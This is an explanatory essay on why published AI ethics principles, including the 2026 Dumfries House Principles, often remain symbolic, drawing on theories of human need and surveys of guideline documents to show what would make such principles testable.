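# Window Dressing in AI Policy: Why Ethical Principles Stay Symbolic and What Makes Them Testable

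## What are AI principles, and when are they window dressing?

AI principles are general statements of what artificial intelligence, or the people who build and use it, should do or respect, such as "AI should be fair." Governments, companies and international bodies have been publishing lists of them since about 2016, usually with between five and two dozen headings. Most of the lists have no legal force. A principle is window dressing when an organisation includes it in a policy but never says what would count as meeting it, and no decision depends on it. Soheil Human and Ryan Watkins used the phrase in 2022 to describe policies that promise to serve human needs without defining or measuring them, but it also applies to many other promises.

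One of the newest lists is the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions among leaders, published on 4 December 2026. Companies that build many of the world's leading AI models helped write it, and its drafters could look back on ten years of earlier attempts.

### Who wrote the Dumfries House Principles, and did anyone sign?

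King Charles III called AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, in September 2026. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) lists the attendees as including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, people from Anthropic and Britain's AI minister. According to *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), Ditchley then developed the text of the principles in confidential talks with participants. The King later spoke of "robust debate" and occasional disagreement. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot tell which sentences the disagreement was about, or whether anyone traded away stronger wording.

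Press reports differ on whether the companies signed. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, citing the BBC. The most first-hand account, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), lists participants from those companies and Amazon among the contributors and quotes an OpenAI executive who welcomes the result, but it names no signatories. *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), the statement from the King's own charity, thanks people for attending and contributing but also names no signatories. Faisal describes a five-page document with no list of signatories. Most likely, the companies helped with the drafting and some praised the outcome, but none formally signed. This matters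 because a company that contributed without signing has not accepted the whole text, and can later say it argued against a particular sentence.

### What the ten principles say

Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) prints all ten headings. The first is that AI is "an essential engine of human progress", and the second is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", where the frontier means the most capable models of the day. Under the remaining headings, AI should serve people and the environment, those who hold power over the technology should answer for how they use it, and human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate". The list is meant to apply to the physical world as well as to software. AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", and people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. The last two headings are that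 AI can and should open up more fulfilling work and spread the benefits of education to the young and the disadvantaged.

Few people would object to any of that. The "practical implications" that the document lists under the headings are more useful. Thesis9, relaying a Politico report, gives an example from the accountability principle, which says that people affected by the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security should be able to appeal to a human if AI played a part. Children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation. Data centres built without community engagement may prove environmentally or politically unsustainable. Faisal adds that decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom must stay with a human, that the physical world here includes robots and self-driving cars, and that AI should protect the entry-level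 jobs where young people start out.

Some of these additions make the principles easier to test. "Human accountability must hold" could mean almost anything, but we can check whether a hospital or a court offers a right of appeal to a person. The sentence on data centres helps less, because it is closer to a political forecast than to an instruction and would be hard to violate.

The principles carry no penalties, and no body checks whether companies follow them. Ditchley left out both on purpose, as its stated aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to frame values and limits against which people can judge their choices. Hassabis defended that approach at the launch. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes him as valuing an initiative that "looks beyond regulation" to questions about the values people want to live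 by. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also welcomed the principles but told the BBC, in Thesis9's summary, that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. The two views do not quite contradict each other, since a society can need both a discussion of values and someone to check on the companies, but the Dumfries text supplies only the discussion.

### What a developer could do with one of them

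An invented case can illustrate the second principle, prudence at the frontier. A developer has finished a new model that, in testing, broke into three of twenty practice computer networks without human help. The head of product wants to release it next week with a filter that blocks hacking requests, but the head of security wants to hold it for two months while outsiders test the filter.

The principle does rule out releasing the model without looking at its risks at all, since a company that did so could hardly call itself prudent. The risks are also broad. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that under the guidelines developers must address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks". So the developer can infer that it should think about serious harm before release, and that somebody should be able to answer for the decision.

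The developer cannot tell from the principles which of its two executives is right. Both can describe their plan as prudent, and the head of product can also appeal to the first principle, since a delay holds back human progress. The principles are not ranked, so the developer cannot tell which should give way. "Prudence" also leaves open which capabilities to test, who should test them, how bad a result has to be to stop the release, and who may overrule the testers. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles*, a news item based on press reports rather than the document itself, similarly argues that almost any product can meet the standard "safe, honest and transparent by design" because nobody has said how to test for it.

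The right of appeal is easier to test. Suppose a hospital uses AI to rank patients for surgery, and a patient asks for a person to reconsider the ranking. Two observers with the same records would mostly agree on whether the patient got one. The rule leaves unclear which decisions count as most consequential and whether the person hearing the appeal has the power to change the ranking. A lawyer could settle those questions quickly, but it is much less obvious how anyone would make "prudence" equally specific. However, the appeal rule applies mainly to the hospital and gives the developer little help in deciding whether to release a model.

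The vocabulary below separates the stages between a principle and a decision. The examples continue the invented case.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A general statement of what AI or its developers should do or respect | "Prudence at the frontier is common sense." |
| Operational criterion | A statement specific enough that two informed people with the same evidence would usually agree whether a developer has met it | "We release no model that can break into a defended company network without human help." |
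| Indicator | An observable fact or measured quantity that serves as evidence that a developer meets the criterion | The number of practice networks, out of twenty, that the model breaks into |
| Threshold | The value of an indicator at which a decision must change | Two networks out of twenty: at that result the release stops |
| Ethics-washing | Signalling a commitment to ethics without having it or without sufficiently putting it into practice | A company praises prudence in public, and no test result ever moves its release dates |

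The threshold of two settles the executives' argument, at least for next week, because three is above it. Two may not be a sensible number, and practice networks may not resemble real ones. A precise rule can be bad, but people can find that out and say so in a way they cannot with "prudence".

Some people who praised the Dumfries text seem to think this work is still to come. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said in Ditchley's announcement that engineers have to turn the principles "into responsible practice". For Lazar, that means being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring the system as it changes, and being ready to intervene when something goes wrong. The operational criteria would have to cover roughly the same things.

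### Vague, insincere or broken

Complaints about AI principles often run together failures that have different causes.

A vague principle gives no guidance on what to do, even when the people who wrote it sincerely believe in it. For example, a committee can believe that AI should respect human dignity and still leave an engineer with no idea what to change.

A promise is insincere when its publisher doesn't intend to keep it, even if the promise is clear. For example, a company might announce that it will publish a safety report before every release, with no plan to write one. This is the plainest form of ethics-washing. The term also covers companies that believe in their principles but do too little to put them into practice, so accusing a company of ethics-washing doesn't always mean accusing it of lying.

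Companies can also break clear promises. LaCasse reports that AI developers made a set of commitments to the White House in September 2026, including one to launch internal safety teams by 31 December. A company that has no such team on 1 January will have broken its promise, even if it was sincere in September. But a clear promise isn't necessarily enforced, and LaCasse notes that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing the deadlines.

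Each failure needs a different remedy. Better drafting fixes vagueness and makes insincerity easier to notice, but it does not make a company sincere. Broken promises require someone with the authority to impose consequences. Vagueness also makes broken promises harder to catch, because nobody can show that a company broke a promise with no definite content. Critics therefore read vagueness as a sign of bad faith, but it is a weak sign on its own because honest committees often write vague text too.

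Thesis9 makes the best case for publishing principles even when nobody enforces them. A written commitment, endorsed in front of a head of state, gives campaigners, journalists and regulators something to quote. If a company that welcomed the Dumfries text later builds a system with no route to a human appeal, or aims manipulative design at children, critics can compare the product with the promise. The argument is sound but limited, because both of its examples come from the text's practical implications rather than its headings. A heading such as "prudence at the frontier" would be much less useful to critics, since a company could claim to have honoured it after nearly any release.

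The heading on prudence in the Dumfries House Principles meets half of the definition of window dressing, since it comes with no test. The other half is that it constrains no decision, which nobody could know within days of publication. KBY Technologies proposes watching for a company that cites the principles when it changes a product or a policy. That would be some evidence of constraint, but it could overstate the principles' influence, because a company can cite them for a change it was going to make anyway.

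### Ten years of principles documents

Statements of AI principles took shape as a genre around 2016, when several large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI and published a set of shared tenets. In January 2017, researchers and executives who met at Asilomar, in California, produced 23 principles, which are reproduced in a California legislative resolution on LegiScan, a database of bills. Under the safety principle, AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their working life, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". The principles therefore included verification from the start, but the safety principle does not specify who decides what is feasible. Google's 2018 principles went further in one respect by listing uses of AI that the company would not pursue, including weapons. Google dropped that list in 2025.

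Governments followed in May 2019, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a Recommendation on AI with five principles, which its members revised in 2024. The 2019 version calls for AI that contributes to well-being and to inclusive, sustainable growth; fairness and respect for human-centred values; transparency and outcomes that people can understand; robust, secure and safe systems; and accountability. The Recommendation is not legally binding, and its safety principle, which says systems should pose no "unreasonable" risk, doesn't specify who judges what is reasonable. The Recommendation has still been very influential as a template. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles* lists the principles in Brazil's national AI strategy, which are the OECD's five almost word for word. New Zealand's principles, in the same collection,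 cover similar ground in different words.

All 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation is longer than the OECD text and more specific in places, but it is not legally binding either. Besides ten principles, it has chapters on what states should do in particular policy areas, and it asks them to introduce ethical impact assessments. It also opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and holds that people should not, as a rule, hand over life-and-death decisions to AI systems. The Dumfries rule that a human must make the decision to kill derives from that last provision.

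After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, AI principles began to focus on the most advanced models. In October 2023, the G7 governments issued principles for developers of these systems through the Hiroshima Process. Under the version hosted by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security, and human rights". The document does not define when a risk becomes substantial. More lists followed, and the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO, 2025), a group of states based in Riyadh, wanted governance to rest on commonly agreed principles that could "bridge regional differences".

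By then, applying the principles was harder than agreeing on their headings. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI in safety-critical systems, finds that the EU, OECD and British texts emphasise similar values but that organisations still struggle to apply them in daily operations. The co-chairs whose recommendations appear in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, list ten "pillars", the first of which is that governance should move beyond "high-level declarations" to practical implementation.

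Some lists try to connect their principles to practice. The Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning publishes nine principles and gives, for each, the failures it guards against and the controls that put it into effect. Under human oversight, one failure is "review in name only", where a person approves whatever the machine proposes, and one control is an impact assessment before a task is automated. The control sets no threshold, so an organisation could carry out a poor assessment and automate the task anyway, but an auditor could ask to see the assessment.

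## What would a policy have to specify before AI can "serve human needs"?

Many AI policies promise that the technology will serve human needs or be "human-centred", and the Dumfries House Principles make a similar promise. Such promises sound more definite than a call for prudence, since anybody can name a few human needs. Human and Watkins (2022), in *Needs and artificial intelligence*, argue that they usually have just as little content. They quote the investor Kai-Fu Lee's prediction that AI "will learn to serve human needs", and ask how it could when researchers don't agree on what needs are. A policy that tells developers to assess needs, and stops there, is what they call window dressing, because it leaves four questions open:

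1. What are needs, and what are they not?
2. Which needs come first?
3. How will anyone measure needs, and tell whether something has satisfied them?
4. How will the needs of society weigh against those of individuals?

The fourth question comes up even with an ordinary chatbot. Training a large language model can take enormous amounts of electricity, which affects society's need for clean energy, but the finished model may help many people with their own needs.

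Human and Watkins wrote their article as a call to action and don't answer the questions. They doubt that a single definition of need could suit everybody. They list seven definitions from different disciplines, and health care alone has at least five interpretations of need. They ask for a working definition for each use, perhaps one for medical AI and a different one for criminal justice.

### Why the word "need" persuades

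In a shorter editorial, *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, Watkins and Human (2022) examine the word "need" itself, starting with the sentence "I need coffee". The speaker presents coffee as necessary and rules out alternatives such as tea. Politicians and advertisers use the word in the same way. Someone who claims that cryptocurrency companies "need national regulations" drops international rules, self-regulation and public education from the discussion without giving any evidence against them.

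Refusing a need also looks morally much worse than refusing a want, because people who don't get what they need come to harm rather than just being disappointed. A head teacher who accepts that "schools need AI tutors" will go on to compare tutors, and may never ask whether the money would do more good paying for another teacher.

Whoever defines a need therefore has a lot of influence over who gets resources. Watkins and Human give the example of a medical AI system. If it lists treatment options, the patient and doctor still choose, but if it determines what the patient needs, it has much more power. People may not notice this because "need" is such an ordinary word.

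### Needs, wants and satisfiers

Human and Watkins use "need" to mean something a system requires for its well-being or to function well. The system can be a person, an organisation or a whole society. A want is something a person desires, whether or not they require it. The two often overlap, as when a hungry person wants lunch, but a company that looks only at what customers buy will learn what they want, which may not be what they need. Human and Watkins think this is why existing economic structures push AI developers towards serving wants.

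A satisfier is the particular thing or activity that meets a need in a given setting. People need nutrition, and carrots, bread or rice can all provide it. Exercising and meeting friends are also satisfiers, and one satisfier can meet several needs at once. A rough way to tell a satisfier from a need is to imagine replacing it with something else. If the person would be just as well off, it is a satisfier. An AI tutor is a satisfier by this test, because a child who learned to read from an aunt instead would be just as well off.

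People who carry out needs assessments for a living often define a need as a gap. In Watkins and Human's version, needs are "gaps between desired accomplishments and current achievements". As a formula:

need = required result − current result

Suppose a patient must be able to walk 200 metres to live at home, and can currently walk 50. The gap is 150 metres. Physiotherapy, a walking frame or new medication might close it, and defining the need as a gap leaves all three options open. Progress is also easy to check, because the gap has a unit and a starting value.

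The weak point in Watkins and Human's version is the word "desired". The patient may desire to run a marathon, and if any desired result can go into the formula, anyone can turn a want into a need by subtracting. So the formula above uses "required" instead. But subtraction cannot show which results a person requires, so a policy has to use a theory of need to identify them.

### Two theories of what people need

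The political economist Ian Gough and the philosopher Len Doyal published one such theory in 1991, which Gough summarises and compares with a rival in *Lists and thresholds*. Doyal and Gough define a need as a goal that holds for everyone, because anyone who fails to reach it suffers serious harm. By serious harm they mean that a person is fundamentally disabled in pursuing their own idea of a good life, whatever it is, and so can't take a proper part in the society around them. Being unhappy is not enough to count as serious harm.

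To take part in any society, people must have a working body and be able to make informed choices. Doyal and Gough therefore identify two basic needs, physical health and autonomy. Autonomy depends on mental health, on understanding one's own culture, and on having opportunities to do things that matter in it. They add a higher level, "critical autonomy", which is the ability to question the rules of one's culture and work with others to change them. Critical autonomy also requires political freedom.

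Few people would object to health and autonomy as goals, but agreeing on them doesn't settle what a government should provide. Soper (1993), in a review that shares the title of the book *A Theory of Human Need*, points out that as claims about universal needs become more abstract, they become less controversial but also less useful for deciding what welfare to provide.

Doyal and Gough try to make abstract needs concrete by listing eleven "intermediate needs". These include nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, appropriate health care, a secure childhood, close relationships, economic security and appropriate education. To be included, something must contribute to health or autonomy in every culture, according to the best evidence from the natural and social sciences. Sexual relationships are excluded because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them.

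The theory also has a rule for how much is enough. More food improves a starving person's health a great deal, then a little, and eventually not at all. The threshold for food is the smallest amount that produces the best attainable level of health. The same rule applies to the other intermediate needs. Doyal and Gough judged what level was attainable by looking at the countries that did best. In the late 1980s they chose Sweden overall, Costa Rica among middle-income countries and Sri Lanka among poor ones. Gough admits that this is not the independent moral standard they set out to find, but it still provides a number that a government can fail to reach.

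The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef and colleagues developed a second theory in *Human Scale Development*, published in English by the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (1989). They propose nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. They argue that these needs are the same in all cultures and periods, and that only the ways of meeting them, which they call satisfiers, change. They concede that there is too little evidence to be certain of this. They put subsistence first and don't rank the other needs, but they hold that a severe enough lack of any need can crowd out everything else.

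Max-Neef and colleagues sort satisfiers into five types. Synergic satisfiers meet several needs at once, as breast-feeding gives a baby both food and affection, while singular ones meet only one. Inhibiting satisfiers oversatisfy one need and make others harder to meet. Violators destroy what they are meant to provide. Examples include censorship and the arms race, which governments justify as protection. Pseudo-satisfiers give people a false sense that a need has been met, and usually spread through advertising or other persuasion. A companion chatbot could be a pseudo-satisfier if a lonely person felt befriended by it but had fewer friends a year later.

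Doyal and Gough classify appropriate education as an intermediate need, while Max-Neef and colleagues classify education as one satisfier of the need for understanding. Both theories value learning to read for what it lets a child go on to do, so this difference matters less than it seems to.

The larger difference is in who fills in the details. Doyal and Gough rely heavily on scientific evidence, so their theory gives a policy writer more help in deciding what counts as a need and how to measure whether people have enough (the first and third questions). Max-Neef and colleagues leave the details to communities. They describe a two-day workshop in which about fifty people list whatever in their society stands in the way of each need, then debate the list and narrow it to the items that matter most. When Colombian academics and university officials did this in Bogotá in 1987, they concluded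 that fear was the deep problem behind their country's violence. The workshop can turn up problems that official statistics miss, but it doesn't produce a threshold for having enough. Neither theory helps much with the fourth question, how to weigh one person's needs against everyone else's.

### What "human-centred" policies leave open

European governments adopted the language of human-centred AI early. NordForsk's *National AI strategies 2017-2023* traces it to the EU's 2018 Coordinated Plan on AI, which aimed for AI that is "human-centric and trustworthy" and encouraged every member state to write its own strategy. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines' two central statements, quoted in *Human-centricity in AI governance* (Sigfrids, Leikas and colleagues, 2023), are that human-centric AI rests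 on a commitment to use AI "in the service of humanity and the common good", with the goal of improving welfare and freedom, and that it strives to keep human values central by ensuring respect for fundamental rights.

These statements answer little of the four questions. They mention welfare, freedom, values and rights, but don't separate what people require from what they would like. They don't rank welfare and freedom, although the two can conflict, and they don't say how to measure either. Fundamental rights are the most specific part, because laws and courts have defined them. On the fourth question, the statements list both the common good and individual freedom without indicating which should take priority. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the expert group asks developers to acknowledge trade-offs and document how they resolved them. An auditor would then have a record to read, but the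 developer would still decide what the balance should be.

The OECD's 2019 Recommendation is slightly better. Its principle on "human-centred values" answers the first question by listing values such as dignity, autonomy, privacy and labour rights, but again doesn't treat them as needs. On the second, it mentions reducing inequalities and including underrepresented groups, which gives some indication of whose needs should come first. It has no measure of success and no rule for weighing society's needs against an individual's. A government could cite either text to support nearly any AI project it wanted to fund.

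Sigfrids and colleagues trace part of the problem to "human-centred design", which began as a way of making products that suit the people who use them. When policymakers borrowed the concept, citizens became "users", which left out people who are affected by a system but never use it, such as a warehouse worker replaced by software. Sigfrids and colleagues also object that policy papers mostly use "human-centric" to mean respect for human rights, which they consider necessary but not enough for human flourishing. And because the term has no agreed definition, officials can't put it into practice, which leaves room for ethics-washing.

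On the other hand, Global Partners Digital's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (2021) treats human-centric approaches as alternatives to a human rights framework. Readers of these policies therefore disagree about whether governments use "human-centric" to mean human rights or in place of them, which is strong evidence that the term is vague.

Human and Watkins make a related complaint about researchers who design human-centred AI. These researchers often mention human needs without defining them or explaining how developers would know that a product had met them. They seem to assume that developers can recognise other people's needs by talking to or watching them. According to Human and Watkins, development economists took a similar approach in the world's poorest countries, and it didn't work.

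### An AI tutor for reading

This example and its numbers are invented. A town has 1,000 ten-year-olds, and a company offers the council an AI tutor that listens to children read and helps with hard words. In its brochure, the company describes the tutor as human-centred. Before signing, the council writes down its answers to the four questions.

| Question | The council's answer |
|---|---|
| What is the need? | To read well enough to follow other schoolbooks, which takes a score of 60 out of 100 on a paper reading test. The tutor is only a possible satisfier. |
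| Who comes first? | The 120 pupils who score below 40 |
| How will the council measure the need, and whether the tutor has met it? | By the gap between each pupil's score and 60, at the start and again after a year, on a new version of the paper test |
| How will it weigh the town against the individual? | The weakest readers come first, even if the town's overall pass rate rises more slowly |

300 pupils score below 60. The 120 in the priority group average 32, so their average gap is 28 points. The last row of the table involves a sacrifice. If the council gave the tutor to children who score 55 to 59, many of them would pass within the year and the town's results would look much better. Children who start at 32 will probably still fail next summer, even if they improve a lot.

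The council can afford only 60 licences, so it draws lots among the 120 children. The other 60 continue with their schools' usual reading help. The draw is fair to the children, and it gives the council a comparison group, which it needs because ten-year-olds get better at reading even without the tutor.

The contract ends after a year unless the pupils with the tutor gain at least five points more than the pupils without it. The council chose five because the same money would pay for reading assistants, who have added about five points in the past. So the council can say that pupils have a need and still compare the tutor with other ways of meeting it.

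A year later, the pupils with the tutor have gone from 32 to 42, and the pupils without it from 32 to 40. The tutor seems to account for only two of the ten points gained, and in groups this small, even those two could be luck. The contract ends, and the council hires reading assistants.

The company objects and sends its own figures. Pupils used the app for an average of 50 minutes a day, 30 of them at home by choice, and 54 of the 60 said they liked it. Nobody disputes these figures, but they show that the children wanted to use the app, whereas the council was paying for them to learn to read. A child who becomes a confident reader may even close the app and pick up a book. If the contract had required 30 minutes of use a day, the tutor would have passed easily, and the company would have had good reason to spend the next year adding games and rewards. In Max-Neef's terms, the tutor may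 have been a pseudo-satisfier. The children and their parents felt that the children were reading a lot, but the gap was still 18 points.

### Who decides what people need?

Council officials made every decision in that example. The parents might have told them that the children couldn't concentrate because the classrooms were too noisy. Critics of needs-based policy worry that experts will decide what other people need and then give it to them whether they like it or not.

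Max-Neef and colleagues share the worry. They describe Latin American technocrats who designed solutions before finding out what the problems were, and they insist that development of this kind has to come from the people concerned and that governments can't impose it by law or decree.

Gough replies that scientific evidence can show which things contribute to health and autonomy in general, but the people affected should help decide which satisfiers would suit them, because they know their own lives. Doyal and Gough accept compromise about satisfiers, but not about the general character of basic needs. In the town, parents and pupils could reasonably reject the tutor or complain that the test misses something important, but they couldn't vote for the weakest readers to stay weak. This partly meets the objection, though Gough admits that the theory still doesn't explain how to resolve disagreements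 between experts and ordinary people.

AI makes the worry more serious. Human and Watkins point out that a system with detailed knowledge of someone's needs could manipulate them. It could, for instance, meet a need only if the person does something else, or persuade them that they need one thing when they need another. For that reason alone, a company that sells a satisfier should not also define the need.

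A different objection is that people may not know what they need. Watkins and Human cite the philosopher Stephen McLeod, who has questioned whether people can know their needs at all. Even if people can know some of their needs, they may miss others, as when someone with undiagnosed diabetes reports only that they are thirsty. Yet Human and Watkins find that research on conversational AI tends to assume that users can tell their needs from their wants and put them into words.

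If people are often wrong about their needs, that is a reason not to build AI simply to give them what they ask for. *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas, 2022) similarly argues that the goal of ethics should not be to satisfy preferences, since preferences can rest on prejudice or false information, and people who live under oppression may learn to want less. But relying less on people's preferences gives more say again to the experts, whom the first objection gave us reason to distrust.

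The solution is probably to improve the conditions under which people judge. Gough reports the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view that people's judgements are more reliable when others respect them as equals, nobody intimidates them, they can learn about the world, and they are secure against desperate want. Parents are better able to choose after seeing both sets of test scores than after seeing only the brochure. If they still disagree with the council after seeing the scores, the council should treat that as a sign that its test might be measuring the wrong thing.

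The last objection is that rights would be a better foundation than needs. Rights have clear advantages, since they come with legal texts and courts, and an individual can claim them against a majority. If the tutor secretly recorded children at home, their right to privacy would count against the tutor even if it raised their reading scores by 20 points. A policy based only on needs might let the reading gains outweigh the intrusion.

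Rights are less useful for choosing between acceptable options. The council can't use a child's right to education to decide whether to pay for a tutor or an assistant, but it can use the size of the reading gap after a year. Tasioulas adds that human rights can't be the whole of AI ethics, because AI damages the environment in ways that go beyond human interests, and because some important values, such as mercy, are not rights. Doyal and Gough derive rights from needs, arguing that a society that expects people to carry out duties must make sure they have what they need to do so. A sensible policy would use both, with rights as limits on what a system may do and needs as the test of whether it is worth having.

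Other critics would start from capabilities, the things a person is actually able to do and be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* describes Nussbaum's version, in which national constitutions would guarantee everyone a list of central capabilities up to a threshold. Danielsen and Roeser (2025), in *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent to the assessment*, note that Nussbaum objects to the idea of universal needs, especially in policymaking. They think needs and capabilities are compatible, and argue that many of the values Nussbaum cares about come from needs, as the value of trust comes from the need for relationships.

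The best argument for capabilities is that they leave people free to say no. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the first could choose to eat. To distinguish them, a policy has to measure whether people could eat, not just how much they do. Gough concedes that the theory of need underplays this distinction, and that the distinction would help against the charge of paternalism. In the theory's defence, Gough points out that its list of needs overlaps a great deal with Nussbaum's list of capabilities, and that Nussbaum mostly leaves each country to set its own thresholds.

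A policy based on capabilities rather than needs still has to answer the four questions. A promise that AI will "expand human capabilities" is just as empty until someone specifies which capabilities, whose come first and how to measure them. However, the choice between needs and capabilities does affect what to measure. Gough notes that Nussbaum makes capability the goal for adults but allows that children may require compulsory education, so a council can reasonably judge an AI reading tutor by whether pupils learn to read. If the council bought an AI adviser to help adults claim benefits, it should check whether residents can get a correct answer when they ask, and let them decide whether to ask.

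## Why are so many AI principles published without criteria?

Human needs are hard to define, which partly excuses drafters of "human-centred" policies for leaving them vague. But drafters rarely supply criteria for the easier principles either. Since 2019, researchers have collected hundreds of AI ethics documents and found that most share a handful of principles, but few explain how to apply or enforce them.

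### What the counts found

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected all the ethical guidelines on AI they could find, 84 documents in total, and looked for recurring principles. No principle appeared in all of them, but 73 mentioned transparency, 68 mentioned justice or fairness, and 60 mentioned avoiding harm. The drafters disagreed, however, about what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. Jobin and colleagues also found it unclear which should take priority when principles conflict and who should enforce them.

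*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 of the best-known guidelines (22 in the published version). Only two included any technical explanation, and both had very little. The guidelines ranged from 75 words by Microsoft to more than 100,000 by the engineers' association IEEE, and by Hagendorff's count even the longest had no notes on technical implementation.

Other researchers looked for enforcement mechanisms. In 2019 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group, launched its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, which at first contained only three or four documents with any sign of oversight or enforcement. A year later Haas and Gießler (2020), in *In the realm of paper tigers*, found ten among more than 160. Even that count may be too high, because under the inventory's definitions a company's guideline could count as binding if the company had an ombudsperson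 who could question a decision, even if they couldn't reverse it. However, AlgorithmWatch excluded legislation, so its inventory was bound to contain mostly weak documents.

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) covers the largest of these collections, 200 documents from 37 countries. It classed 98% of them as containing guidelines with no legal force, and only 4.5% as proposing binding rules (a document could do both). Even among documents from governments, which unlike companies and charities can make law, only 18.7% proposed anything binding. Only 111 of the 200 documents defined AI.

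These studies support each other less than they seem to, because they share many documents. Corrêa and colleagues took much of their sample from AlgorithmWatch's inventory. Almost two thirds of the documents in their sample date from 2017 to 2019, so the totals mostly reflect one burst of activity.

A more recent collection, in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), has a similar balance. Of its 13 documents, which the EU, the UN, the OECD and similar bodies published between 2018 and August 2025, only the EU's AI Act is a regulation.

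None of this shows what developers do. A company can publish a vague principle and apply a strict internal test, or publish a detailed test and ignore it. Counting documents also gives a start-up's web page the same weight as the OECD Recommendation, which governments around the world have copied. AlgorithmWatch argues that guidelines have more influence than they appear to, since companies now discuss algorithmic bias almost by default when they introduce a system. That may be true, but scandals and academic research could also have prompted those discussions. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) finds limited evidence that the hundreds of frameworks have changed how developers design AI. Researchers have to study developers' decisions, for example by showing an ethics code to only some of them and comparing their choices.

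### What medicine had and AI lacked

Doctors have long relied on four principles that are no more precise than most AI principles: respect the patient's autonomy, do good, avoid harm and be just. The expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines chose four very similar ones. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that the resemblance is misleading, because medicine's principles worked because of four things that AI development lacked.

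**Common aims and duties to the person served.** A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get better, and the doctor has a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no comparable relationship with the people their systems affect. Someone denied a loan by a bank's software may never have heard of the company that built it, and that company's main duties are to its shareholders. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (2019), Mittelstadt describes developers as "often well-meaning" but likely to put commercial interests first.

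This gap is about as wide in 2026 as it was in 2019. The AI Act requires some developers to protect people's safety and rights, but this duty is much weaker than a doctor's. For example, a loan system can meet every requirement in the Act and still put the bank's interests ahead of the applicant's.

Medicine has a professional history and detailed norms that AI development lacks. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. Its current code gives detailed opinions on a wide range of practices. Disasters drove much of the change. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American research rules in the 1970s followed the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Software engineers have codes too, but Mittelstadt found them short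 and theoretical. AI developers also come from many disciplines and often never see the people their decisions affect.

Seven years is too short to close this gap. People still don't need a licence to build AI, and an engineer expelled from their professional association can go back to work the next day. But medicine took more than a century to get from its first code to its present one, so part of the difference is that AI is young.

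Mittelstadt found that AI lacked medicine's proven methods for turning principles into practice. Doctors seldom reason directly from "do good" when treating patients. They follow hospital policies and precedents that ethics committees and professional boards have worked out over many cases. Researchers had proposed ways to build values into technology, but they had mostly tried them in universities, where there was no pressure to ship a product.

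There are now plenty of methods. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, counted 938 tools in an OECD catalogue in July 2025, including software that measures bias, checklists and training courses. They also found 24 trust marks, labels certifying that an AI system meets certain criteria for trustworthiness. Many of the tools deal with transparency, fairness or robustness, but few deal with security or the environment. Most of the trust marks apply to systems that are already built or running, when a flaw in the data may be expensive to fix.

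Mittelstadt asked for *proven* methods, though, and a catalogue doesn't show that its tools work. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes "gates" at each stage of development, where measured thresholds determine whether a model moves forward or goes back. These gates are much closer to an operational criterion than anything in the 2019 guidelines. Catapang explains how to evaluate them but has not yet done so.

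**Legal and professional accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose a malpractice case or a licence, but in 2019 a developer who ignored a principle usually risked only bad publicity. AI has since changed most in this area, at least on paper, because the AI Act carries large fines. International law has moved more slowly. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, but none of the signatories had ratified it by March 2026, according to Golpayegani and colleagues.

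AI principles can also rely on the existing accountability rules of an established profession. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) examines 49 American governance documents, mostly connected with North Carolina, including a 2024 ethics opinion on lawyers' use of AI. A state bar can already end the careers of lawyers who misuse AI, but it has no such authority over the companies that sell them the software.

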